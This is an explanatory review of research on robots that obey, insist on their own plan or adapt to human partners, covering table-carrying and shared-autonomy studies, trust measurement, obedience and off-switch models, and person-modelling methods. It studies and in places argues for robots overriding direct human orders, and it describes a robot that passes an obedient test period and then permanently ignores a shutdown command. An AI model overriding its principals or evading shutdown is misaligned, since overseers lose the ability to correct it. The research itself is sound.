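# Adaptive versus obedient robots in human-robot teams: overriding human preferences and its effect on performance and trust

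## What it means for a robot to obey, insist or adapt

A person and a robot working on a task together may favor different ways of doing it. The robot can obey by doing what the person asks, insist on the plan it rates higher, or adapt by testing how willing the person is to change and choosing accordingly. Its choice affects how well the team does the task and whether the person keeps trusting the robot.

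A much-used example comes from Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*. A person and HERB, a mobile robot that can grip and carry things, have to take a table out of a room. To get it through the door, they must first turn it one way or the other. One way leaves the robot facing the door, where its forward sensor has a clear view of the opening. The other leaves it facing away. The person does not know about the sensor and may well prefer the second way. In the simulated version, the table starts out tilted slightly in that direction, which makes the turn look shorter.

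People took part in that version on a screen, clicking a button to turn the table clockwise or counterclockwise. If the robot turned the same way, a video showed the table rotating. If it turned the other way, the table didn't move and the person saw a message about the mismatch.

An *obedient robot* always follows the person's order or preferred way of doing the task. A *fixed robot* always pursues the plan it rates best, whatever the person does. An *adaptive robot* estimates how willing the person is to change plans, then insists or yields accordingly. Some papers call this mutual adaptation, because either partner may change. An *override* is any robot action that goes against what the person is currently ordering or signalling. A *refusal* is an override in which the robot declines to carry out a direct order.

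What happens to the table depends on the partner as much as on the robot:

| | Stubborn partner | Flexible partner |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient robot | The table goes out with the robot facing away from the door | The same, although this partner would have switched |
| Fixed robot | The table does not move until the person gives in | The person switches and the robot faces the door |
| Adaptive robot | The robot tries the better way, meets resistance and yields | The robot holds its direction, the person switches and the robot faces the door |

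The obedient robot never tries the better way, so it misses the chance to bring a flexible partner round to it. With the fixed robot, a stubborn partner must either give in or leave the table stuck in the room. The adaptive robot avoids both outcomes, but it needs some steps to learn how the partner responds, and during those steps the two pull against each other and the table doesn't move. Nikolaidis and colleagues illustrate this with simulated partners who differ in *adaptability*, the probability that a person who disagrees with the robot switches to the robot's plan at the next step. With a partner whose adaptability is zero, the robot tries to turn the table its own way for two steps and then complies. With a partner whose adaptability is one, the robot runs the same program and brings the person round after a single step of disagreement.

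### Orders, preferences and goals

"Doing what the person wants" can mean several things, as the table task shows. The *literal order* is the instruction or signal of the moment, here a click on the counterclockwise button. The person's *preferred way of doing the task* is the plan behind the click, which ends with the robot facing away from the door. Their *underlying goal* is the purpose of that plan, presumably to get the table through the door undamaged. The researchers also define a *team goal* through a reward for reaching either orientation, which is larger when the robot ends up facing the door.

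The word "goal" can be misleading here, because Nikolaidis and colleagues use it to mean a way of doing the task. They label the two orientations "Goal A" and "Goal B". A robot that departs from the person's "goal" may therefore still serve their purpose in carrying the table.

A person can accidentally give an order that doesn't match their preference. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a child who unintentionally switches a self-driving car to manual mode, which nobody wanted. A preference can also fail to serve the person's underlying goal when they lack information. In the table example, the person might have chosen the other orientation if they had known about the sensor.

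The gap between the person's underlying goal and the researchers' definition is harder to see. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) asked each participant which of two bottles a robot arm should take first, then set the other bottle as the better one. This represented cases where, for instance, one bottle is heavier and should go into the bin first. It is a sensible way to guarantee a disagreement, but the researchers simply stipulated which bottle was better, and the participant had no stake in it. In most experiments on this question, *team performance* means the team's score on a measure of this kind, so a higher score benefits the person only to the extent that the measure tracks something the person wants.

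### Shared autonomy

The bottle task is an example of *shared autonomy*, in which a person steers a robot, for example by joystick, and the robot decides how to combine that input with its own plan. One important application is robot arms for people with limited use of their arms. A joystick gives only crude control of a complicated robot arm, and steering every movement by hand is tedious. So the robot uses the joystick input to estimate which object the user wants and helps move the arm to it.

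Earlier assistance methods of this sort assumed that the user had picked the right object. Nikolaidis and colleagues drop that assumption because a user can steer the gripper into an unstable grasp and lose the object, or stack something heavy on something fragile.

Insisting means something different when a person guides a robot arm with a joystick than when a person and a robot carry a table together. Both partners push on the table, and it stays still if they push in opposite directions with equal force. The person can therefore block the robot, so even a robot built only to finish quickly has a reason to give way to someone who will not yield. With the joystick, only the arm's motion has any physical effect, so a robot built only to maximise the task score would ignore the joystick and go straight to the bottle it rates higher.

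The designers then have to replace the veto with something else. Nikolaidis and colleagues subtract a penalty from the robot's reward whenever the person is likely to think the robot is going for a different bottle from theirs. If the user is stubborn, the penalties add up until the robot gets more reward by yielding than by pursuing the better bottle. Designers can't work out the right size of the penalty from facts about the bottles, so they have to judge how much the person's say should count.

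### Keeping a running estimate of something hidden

An adaptive robot has to act on things it cannot observe, such as which bottle the user wants or how ready they are to switch. The usual tool is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the robot takes an action, the state changes with certain probabilities and the team earns some reward. "Markov" means what comes next can be predicted from the present state and action alone. "Partially observable" means the robot cannot see all of the state.

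The robot stores a probability for each possibility for the part it cannot see. This set of probabilities is its *belief*, which the robot revises each time the person acts. It multiplies each possibility's probability by how likely the person's action would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the arm starts with even odds on the two bottles. A user heading for the left bottle pushes the joystick left 60% of the time, forward 30% of the time and right, by mistake, 10% of the time (the figures are invented). A user heading for the right bottle pushes right 60% of the time, forward 30% and left 10%. The user pushes left. That push is six times as likely from someone heading left, so the odds become six to one, or 86%, for the left bottle. The user then pushes forward, which is equally likely for either bottle, so the estimate stays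 at 86%. Another push left raises the odds to 36 to one, or about 97%. Then the user's hand slips and pushes the joystick right, and the odds fall back to six to one. The left bottle is still much more likely, but a robot that simply followed each push would now be moving the wrong way.

The example leaves out that real users change their minds. The model for the bottle task allows for this by shifting some probability from one bottle to the other between pushes. The estimate also depends on the figures designers put into the model. If they misjudge how people handle a joystick, the robot can become very sure of the wrong bottle.

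The robot then uses its belief to choose an action. Solving a POMDP means computing a rule that gives an action for every belief the robot might hold and earns as much reward as possible, on average, over the whole task. A robot that turns the table towards the better orientation may make no progress on that step, but it learns something from the person's response about how the next steps will go, and the rule accounts for the value of that information. The table and bottle studies use a variant, the mixed-observability Markov decision process, which keeps the visible and hidden parts of the state separate to save computation.

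### Trust and how researchers measure it

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) uses Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude is distinct from the behaviour it may lead to. Under this definition, someone who is certain of the outcome or has nothing to lose has no need of trust.

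The simplest measure of trust is an agreement scale. After the table task, participants rated the statement "HERB is trustworthy" on five points. A single item is quick to answer, but each respondent must decide what "trustworthy" means. They may take it to mean following the literal order or serving the goal behind it.

Some studies measure trust with several questions. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used four from an older questionnaire by Muir, including "To what extent can you count on the robot to do its job?", and averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses two longer scales that measure different things. The first covers people's judgements of the robot's performance, such as the percentage of the time it was reliable. The second covers their experience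 of being near it, with items like "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A robot that insists on turning a table its own way could plausibly score well on one and badly on the other.

Researchers also infer trust from behaviour. *Reliance* means letting the robot act without intervening. In a task designed by Chen and colleagues, a robot clears a table, and as it reaches for each object, the person either lets it continue or takes the object themselves. Intervening scores zero. If the person lets the robot continue, a water bottle earns 1 point when the robot succeeds and loses nothing when it fails. A can of fish earns 2 points or loses 4, and a wine glass earns 3 or loses 9.

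Behaviour is an imperfect guide to attitude, as these scores illustrate. Someone who wants the highest expected score and thinks the robot succeeds with probability *p* will leave it the glass only when 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) is above zero, which requires *p* to be above 75%. The threshold is about 67% for the can, and any chance of success is enough for the bottle. A person who puts the robot's success rate at 70% will therefore let it take the bottles and the can but stop it at the glass, because the stakes differ even though their opinion of the robot stays the same. Kohn and colleagues point out that a busy person may also leave a robot alone because they have no attention to spare.

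Questionnaires and behaviour can thus give different answers about the same robot, so interpreting a claim that an override "preserved trust" requires knowing how trust was measured. This can be difficult with the published research. de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 papers on trust in robots and found that ten gave no definition of trust and nine measured it with custom questions.

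### Where the question comes from

The idea that a machine should sometimes depart from its literal instructions goes back at least to the "Do What I Mean" systems of 1970, which tried to act on a user's intent. At Indiana University, Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, teamed people with a robot that could make its own decisions and decline commands. At Carnegie Mellon University, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) introduced the adaptability model in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*, a year before the longer table study and the bottle study. In 2017, Milli and colleagues at Berkeley analysed mathematically what is lost when a robot follows every order. Researchers have recently revived the case for disobedient teammates, using guide dogs as the model because they learn to disobey a handler's unsafe commands.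 Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues for building that capacity into artificial teammates, and Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, treat the choice as a game between a person who proposes actions and an assistant that can block them.

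## Deciding whether the robot may depart from instructions

A designer who lets a robot override people needs a reason to expect the overrides to help. Milli and colleagues provide one using a model of one person and one robot. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot shares the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on, so the robot has to infer this from the orders.

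Each action has *features*, numbers that measure aspects that might matter, such as the length of a route or the roughness of the ground. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Only the person knows the weights, written θ. To simplify the analysis, Milli and colleagues make each step independent of the next, so the robot never has to accept a poor action now for a better position later.

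The person also makes mistakes. The model treats them as *noisily rational*, meaning they give each possible order with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). The worse an order is, the less often they give it. The parameter β sets the amount of noise. If the person chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, they order the better one 88% of the time when β = 0.5 and 62% of the time when β = 2. They are almost never wrong when β is near zero and choose almost at random when β is very large.

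The robot's *obedience*, O, is the probability that it follows the order. Its *autonomy advantage*, Δ, is the expected extra reward it earns by using its own judgement instead of following every order:

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

When the robot obeys, the two actions are the same and the difference is zero. Any gain has to come from steps on which the robot disobeys, so Δ can be above zero only if O is below one. Disobedience doesn't guarantee a gain, since a robot can constantly override people and lose reward as a result.

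### An example with two routes

In an invented example, a robot and a person reach a fork where the better route earns 1 and the other earns 0. From its sensor readings, the robot estimates a probability of 0.8 that the right-hand route is better. The person, who has not seen the readings, orders the robot to go left.

Suppose the robot's sensors, which are correct 80% of the time, favor the right-hand route, but the person, whose orders are correct 70% of the time, orders it to go left. Either the right-hand route is better and the person is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or the left-hand route is better and the person is right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability that the right-hand route is better is therefore 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, and the robot should override the order. If the person's orders are correct 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.08/0.26,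 or 0.31, and the robot should obey. The two routes are equally likely to be better when the person is as reliable as the sensors, at 80%.

Over many trips with the 70% person, the robot always goes right, because an order to go right only confirms its reading. It takes the better route 80% of the time, against 70% for an obedient robot, so Δ is 0.10. Its obedience is the probability that the person orders it to go right, which is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The robot overrides the person on 38% of trips for an average gain of 0.10 points per trip, and more than a third of those overrides are mistakes.

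If the robot's 0.8 should have been 0.6, it still goes right every time but takes the better route on only 60% of trips, so it loses 0.10 compared with obeying. It loses the same amount if its sensors are as good as it assumes but the person is correct 90% of the time instead of 70%. In both cases, the robot still calculates a gain of 0.10.

### Why the best robot sometimes disobeys

A robot with correct probabilities can't do worse on average by using its judgement than by obeying, because obeying is always one of its options. In Milli and colleagues' model, the optimal robot averages the weights over all the possibilities consistent with the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best under that average. They prove that its Δ is not negative at any step.

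They also prove that this robot obeys blindly if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Someone who never errs gives an order only when it is the best action under their true weights, so each order rules out every set of weights that would have favored another action. All the remaining sets rank the current order first, so their average does too, and the robot obeys. If the person sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognize mistaken orders and stops following them. In the long run, Δ rises to its maximum, and O falls to the probability that an order is optimal.

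A robot can gain more by departing from a less rational person's orders, because there are more errors to correct. But those orders also reveal less about what the person wants, so the robot needs more of them before it can tell a mistake from a preference. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, Δ settled at a higher value with more erratic people but took longer to get there. A robot that works with each person for only a few minutes may never achieve that gain.

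*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), examines the related choice of whether a robot should let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to allow or stop the action. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 1 on average. Waiting for someone who always decides correctly yields 1.5, because they stop the action when it would do harm. If they decide wrongly a quarter of the time, waiting yields only 1, and if they are wrong more often, the robot does better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

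The robot's uncertainty matters as much as the person's reliability. A robot that is already sure its action is good gains nothing by waiting for the person, so an overconfident robot is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person with limited rationality: the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume some level of uncertainty in a single decision. In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot's uncertainty shrinks as it receives more orders, and so does its obedience.

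At the fork, the robot and the person each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot in this position may do best by not always deferring, even to a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, an assistant knows which operating system a piece of file-deletion code was written for, but only the user knows which system the computer runs. Code for the new system crashes the old one, while code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one. Always asking before running the code scores 1 on average, while running old-system code immediately and asking only about new-system code scores 1.75. The paper also proves that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. The robot would therefore not need to override the person at the fork if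 it could show them its readings and they were able to weigh them.

### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

All the guarantees for the optimal robot assume that it has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues themselves warn that if the model is wrong, "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret", meaning that the robot can do worse by departing from instructions than by obeying them.

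To test the effects of a wrong model, the researchers simulated a robot choosing among 10 actions at each step, with 10 features and β = 2. The robot used *maximum likelihood*, picking the weights that made the orders so far most probable and ignoring any prior expectations about the weights. When its model left out features, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and Δ could turn negative, meaning plain obedience would have been better. When its model included extra features, the robot obeyed more than it did with the correct model, and Δ still rose to its maximum.

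A wheelchair user might tell a robot to take the longer of two routes because the shorter one has cobblestones. If the robot's model covers only distance and traffic, the order looks like a mistake, and the robot takes the shorter route instead. Extra features make the robot more likely to obey because they give it more ways to explain an order. It may attribute the choice to an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the buildings, but it still takes the requested route. Further orders then push the weights on irrelevant features towards zero. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should risk including too many features rather than too few.

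That advice may not carry over to robots that learn from a handful of corrections. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants corrected a robot arm by typing instructions. The proposed method kept performing well after it had learned what they wanted, but every method compared with it got worse as it accumulated spurious features. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the extra features vary independently of those that matter, and the robot keeps receiving orders until it has learned which are which, whereas a few typed corrections give a robot much less evidence.

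The robot can also be wrong about β. This does not affect the maximum-likelihood robot's actions. The probability of each order depends only on the weights divided by β, so a robot that assumes double the true β estimates weights twice as large, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The error can change the optimal robot's actions because that robot combines the orders with prior expectations about the weights, and β determines how much the orders count against those expectations. In the fork example, changing the person's assumed reliability from 70% to 90% reversed the optimal choice. A maximum-likelihood robot would ignore the sensor reading and go left in both cases, since a person who is right more than half the time is more likely to order left when left is better. It therefore does not need an accurate estimate of the person's reliability, but it gives up the gain of 0.10.

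This robustness covers only the amount of random noise, and people also err systematically. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with particular biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A robot that treated a biased person's errors as random could do worse than one that learned nothing from that person, but a robot that knew the bias could learn more than it would from a perfectly rational person. In the paper's driving example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like going fast, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they do, so only the short-sighted driver's actions reveal that preference.

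Other errors concern which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the product in flashy packaging because they could not properly judge the cheaper one. A robot that overlooks this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, this kind of error makes the robot learn the opposite of what the person wants. It remains unclear how accurate the robot's model of the person must be in practice. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in this model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses the biases. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

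### Safeguards against a wrong model

The simplest safeguard is to have the robot follow every order for a fixed number of steps while it learns, and only then start to use its judgement. Milli and colleagues propose a more general version, in which the robot obeys with some probability at each step and otherwise acts on its estimate. As long as that probability falls to zero over time, Δ still reaches its maximum in the long run.

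Obedience at the start gives the robot time to learn the weights, but it can't supply a missing feature. Milli and colleagues devised a test to detect missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot that has seen only one order will follow it as long as some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. During the obedient period, the robot therefore checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had been the first. Almost every order passes when the robot has the right features, but many fail when it has too few. For example, a robot with a single feature can justify only two of ten possible orders, those for the actions with the most and the least of that feature.

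If too many orders fail the test, the robot stays obedient from then on. In the simulations, a robot that used its first ten orders for this test earned more than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. The test is strict with so few orders, because if the designer tolerates a failure rate of 5%, one inexplicable order in ten makes the robot permanently obedient. Erring toward obedience is safer, but it may discard a useful model.

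A robot can pass this kind of test and still be dangerous. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose software confuses two actions and always performs the worse one when left to itself. During a period when the robot must obey, the person keeps ordering the better action, and the robot appears to predict every order perfectly. Once that period ends, it performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, the robot permanently ignores the shutdown command.

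Carey argues for a small, separately verified module that shuts the robot down on command, whatever the rest of its software computes. In one example, the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward. The expected reward is negative whatever the person orders, unless the robot has a hard-coded shutdown, which lets the person secure an expected reward of 0.9. The module alone is not enough, because the robot may be able to avoid the situations in which the command works. Still, the argument is a good reason to keep the stop command out of the calculation that decides on other overrides.

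### Robots that notice what they cannot explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) later tested a related idea on real robot arms, which people corrected by pushing. For each push, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed the features in its model by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes almost straight down, close to that minimum, while someone trying to level a tilted cup may lower the arm only by accident, with a much less efficient push. The robot treats the inefficiency as a sign that the person cares about something outside its model, and it changes its feature weights little or not at all.

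Twelve participants corrected either the height or the tilt of a cup, with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model. When the feature was missing, the robot that judged its own understanding ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. When the feature was present, the two performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the first robot. This method keeps the robot from spoiling parts of the task that were already right, but it does not make the robot obey the correction, so a robot whose model lacks tilt still does not learn to level the cup.

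The method can also fail to detect that its model lacks a feature. In a separate set of demonstrations, some people who moved the cup away from their own body also happened to keep it away from a laptop. The robot had no feature for the body, so it confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow with richer models, in which some wrong explanation will nearly always fit. This complicates the advice to add surplus features, which make the robot more obedient but can also hide that an important feature is missing.

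The robot can also ask the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that looks for features that vary widely across someone's demonstrations. If a cup passes a laptop at many different distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on something else. The robot says which feature it is unsure about and requests more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, these demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after people saw the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. The improvement is small, and the researchers ensured that the robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the value of asking but not the robot's ability to work out what to ask about. A robot that knows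 a feature is missing still has to learn it, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes letting people teach new features by moving the arm or rearranging the objects around it.

### Experiments with people, and the absence of trust

Milli and colleagues' model is closely related to *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine work towards a shared reward that only the person knows at the start. Until recently, researchers had solved such games only for very small problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the design. There were more than 10^400 possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

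Participants built the same house alone and with different helpers. They rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. The assistant learned from corrections. After it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

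The same project casts doubt on the assumption that people are noisily rational. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of how people build. A model that approximated noisy rationality predicted real actions far worse than models trained on recordings of people, and it completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real participants completed 25%. The researchers therefore trained their assistant with a simulated person that combined imitation of the recordings with planning.

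A more cautious design avoids guessing distant goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), 18 people tried a coding assistant that completes only what it can confidently predict they will type next. They preferred it to a standard assistant and accepted a larger share of its suggestions (8.1% against 6.2%), though it made fewer of them (about 208 per person against 333). This study and the Minecraft one support the claim that machines can infer what people want. But neither had the machine override a direct order, so they don't show how people respond when a machine acts on that inference against their instructions.

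The theory doesn't settle that question either, because it doesn't model trust. In Milli and colleagues' model, the person's orders depend only on the current situation and their own preference weights, so being overridden 99 times doesn't change how they give the hundredth order. They never give up on the robot, exaggerate their orders to get their way or take over the task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) relaxes this a little by letting the person consider the robot's current beliefs when choosing actions, but the person still acts only to maximise the shared reward.

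Milli and colleagues' model also has no penalty for overriding the person, whereas the bottle study penalized disagreement. At the fork, the robot gained 0.10 per trip by overriding on 38% of trips. If annoyance or lost trust took away more than about 0.26 per override, the robot would do better to obey.

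## Estimating how willing a person is to change plans

Unlike the person in Milli and colleagues' model, someone carrying a table with a robot reacts to what the robot does, so the robot has to predict whether they will switch to its way of turning the table if it persists. Nikolaidis and colleagues modelled these reactions in the table study with the *Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model*. It represents a person's willingness to change as a single number, their adaptability α, which the robot has to estimate from a few moves.

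### The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model

The model starts from a short list of *modes*, or ways of doing the task. Each mode specifies both partners' actions in every situation. In the table task, both partners turn the table clockwise in one mode and counterclockwise in the other. Each click fits only one mode, so the robot can identify the person's mode from the click.

"Bounded memory" refers to the person's memory. People have little time to reason in a fast task, so the model assumes that they consider only the last *k* steps and take the robot's mode to be the one it followed most often in those steps. The model infers the person's own mode in the same way.

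When the two modes differ, the person's next action follows the robot's mode with probability α and their own with probability 1 − α. If the robot never yields, someone with α = 0.25 has a 25% chance of switching at each step and a 76% chance of switching at least once within five steps. Under this rule, anyone whose α is above zero will eventually switch if the robot persists.

People also take actions that fit neither their own mode nor the robot's. The model gives such actions a small probability, ε. Without it, the model would treat these actions as impossible, and the robot could not update its belief after seeing one. When one occurs, the robot does not change its estimate of α but adds the action to its record of the person's actions. The table task has only two modes, so every click fits one partner's mode when the partners disagree, and ε matters only in tasks with more options.

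### Updating the estimate

The robot considers five values of α and starts by giving each a probability of 0.2. The first clash leaves these unchanged, because the person chose before seeing what the robot would do. At the next choice, a person with adaptability α insists with probability 1 − α, so if they insist, the robot multiplies the five probabilities by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The results add up to 0.5, and dividing by that total gives the second row below. If the person switches instead, the robot multiplies by α.

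| What the person does | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Insists once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Insists twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Switches at once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

A single click moves the mean from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75. The robot needs to learn this quickly in a task that lasts only a few steps, but with so little evidence, its starting belief also has a large effect. A uniform starting belief is probably wrong. In a simulated task where 65 people had to pass the robot in a hallway, the final estimates averaged 0.85 for people who switched sides and 0.07 for those who did not. Some gap is inevitable because the groups are defined by who switched, but an average of 0.85 suggests that most people who switched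 did so almost immediately.

Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, therefore learned the starting belief from data. They estimated each participant's α by dividing the number of times the participant switched to the robot's mode by the number of disagreements, then used the distribution of these estimates as the robot's belief about the next person. The ratio gives more extreme estimates than the update above. For example, someone who gives way after one disagreement scores 1 instead of 0.75.

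### How much the person remembers

Nikolaidis and colleagues first tried the table task with *k* = 1, in an online pilot with 30 people. Most participants rated the robot highly, but some were strongly dissatisfied. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched directions back and forth, like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side.

The short memory led the robot to misread these exchanges. Suppose the robot turns clockwise and the person counterclockwise for two steps. Then each gives way to the other, so they clash again with their directions reversed. On the fourth step, the person goes back to counterclockwise. With *k* = 1, the robot compares this click only with the step before, when the robot itself was turning counterclockwise. It concludes that the person has adopted its direction, although they have just returned to their own plan. With *k* = 3, the person's most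 frequent direction over the previous three steps is counterclockwise and the robot's is clockwise, so the same click counts as insisting. Starting from the uniform belief, the mean estimate of α after the fourth step is 0.575 with *k* = 1 and 0.425 with *k* = 3, so the robot with the shorter memory has become more confident that it can get the person to change plans.

The researchers used *k* = 3 for the main experiment because they had found that it described people's behaviour in this task accurately. A longer memory increases the number of possible histories and makes the robot slower to detect a real change of mind. With two partners and two modes, there are 4 possible histories for *k* = 1, 64 for *k* = 3 and 4,096 for *k* = 6. The right length depends on the task. In the bottle study, Nikolaidis and colleagues found *k* = 1 sufficient because most people who changed bottles were reacting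 to the arm's latest movement.

### When the goal is hidden too

With a joystick, a single push doesn't settle which bottle the user wants, as in the earlier example. The user faces the same difficulty, since an arm moving straight ahead could be going for either bottle. The robot therefore has to estimate the user's current goal and their adaptability together, so it stores a probability for every combination of the two. After each joystick input, it computes

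b′(α, m′) ∝ P(input | m′) × Σₘ P(m′ | m, α, robot's motion) × b(α, m)

Here b is the old belief, b′ the new one, m the bottle the user wanted a moment ago and m′ the bottle they want now. The robot first calculates how likely each user is to have switched bottles, given the arm's latest movement. The chance of a switch is α multiplied by the probability that the user thinks the arm is heading for the other bottle. The robot then applies the usual belief update for the new input.

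The invented joystick figures from earlier (60% towards the wanted bottle, 30% forward, 10% the wrong way) show how much the noise matters. Suppose the robot is certain that the user wanted the left bottle, has a uniform belief about α and clearly moves the arm right. If the user pushes left, the mean estimate of α falls to 0.32, compared with 0.25 at the table, because a user who has just switched might still push left by mistake. A push to the right raises the estimate to 0.68, and a push forward leaves it at 0.5.

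The estimate moves even less if the arm's motion is ambiguous. If the arm goes straight ahead and the user thinks either bottle is equally likely, a push left lowers the mean only to 0.43, since the user may not have noticed any disagreement. Uncertainty about which bottle the user wants has a similar effect. If the robot initially gives the two bottles equal odds and moves plainly to the right, a push to the right raises the mean only to 0.57, because the user may have wanted that bottle all along.

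A stubborn user may not get their choice if the robot learns too slowly. In the simulations for the bottle study, the arm sometimes went to the robot's preferred bottle even when α was zero. These simulated users had happened to push forward at the start, and by the time the robot recognised them as stubborn, the arm was so close to that bottle that it kept going.

### One number per person

Both studies assume that α stays fixed throughout a task and applies to every way the robot might disagree. The experiments on verbal communication give reason to doubt the second assumption. Nikolaidis and colleagues separately modeled *compliance*, the probability that a person follows a spoken command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". When they collected data to estimate it, most participants obeyed the command immediately, and people were generally more willing to follow a command than to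 give way to a robot that just turned the table the other way.

In a test of the robots with 151 people, 60% of participants adopted the robot's plan when it could only act, and all of them did when it could also give commands. A robot that has only pushed against someone may therefore have a poor estimate of how they would respond to a command. The 100% should not be taken too literally, because participants were clicking buttons on a web page and lost nothing by giving way.

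Willingness may also change during the task. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) models a person who becomes more stubborn the longer the robot leads them the wrong way. At each step, the person's total discomfort, *g*, increases by the probability that they would have preferred a different path. Their stubbornness is φ₀ × exp(*g*/η), where φ₀ is their initial stubbornness and η is their tolerance. Once stubbornness exceeds 1, the person takes the lead for the rest of the task. For instance, if φ₀ is 0.5 and the robot keeps moving in a direction the person certainly does not want, someone with η = 5 takes over after four steps and someone with η = 15 after eleven.

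In this model, each further clash brings the person closer to taking over, whereas in the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model it gives them another chance to switch. The evidence for the newer model is thin. Mahmud and colleagues estimated η by showing 20 people videos of a leading robot and asking when they would stop following it; the participants did not carry anything themselves. Their answers are enough to calculate a tolerance for each person, but they do not test whether stubbornness grows exponentially.

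Other researchers treat leading and following as roles that a person can move between. Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, point out that someone who normally likes to lead may prefer to follow during a difficult part of the task, and that a good worker may tire. Their robot, which they tested with 48 participants, continually updates separate estimates of the person's preference and performance. It can take back the lead from someone who is doing badly, even if that person would rather keep it. Separate estimates matter because wanting to lead is a poor indicator of leading well.

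He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, make a person's role depend on their beliefs about the robot. A self-driving car approaching an intersection compares the other driver's movements with those it would expect from a driver who means to go first and from one who means to yield. It then updates its belief about the driver's role by Bayes' rule, much as the table robot does. But the driver is also judging the car, and tends to yield if its movements suggest it will go first. Willingness to give way then depends partly on the robot's own behaviour, and a fixed α cannot represent that dependence. He and colleagues have shown this only in simulation.

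### Why people switch

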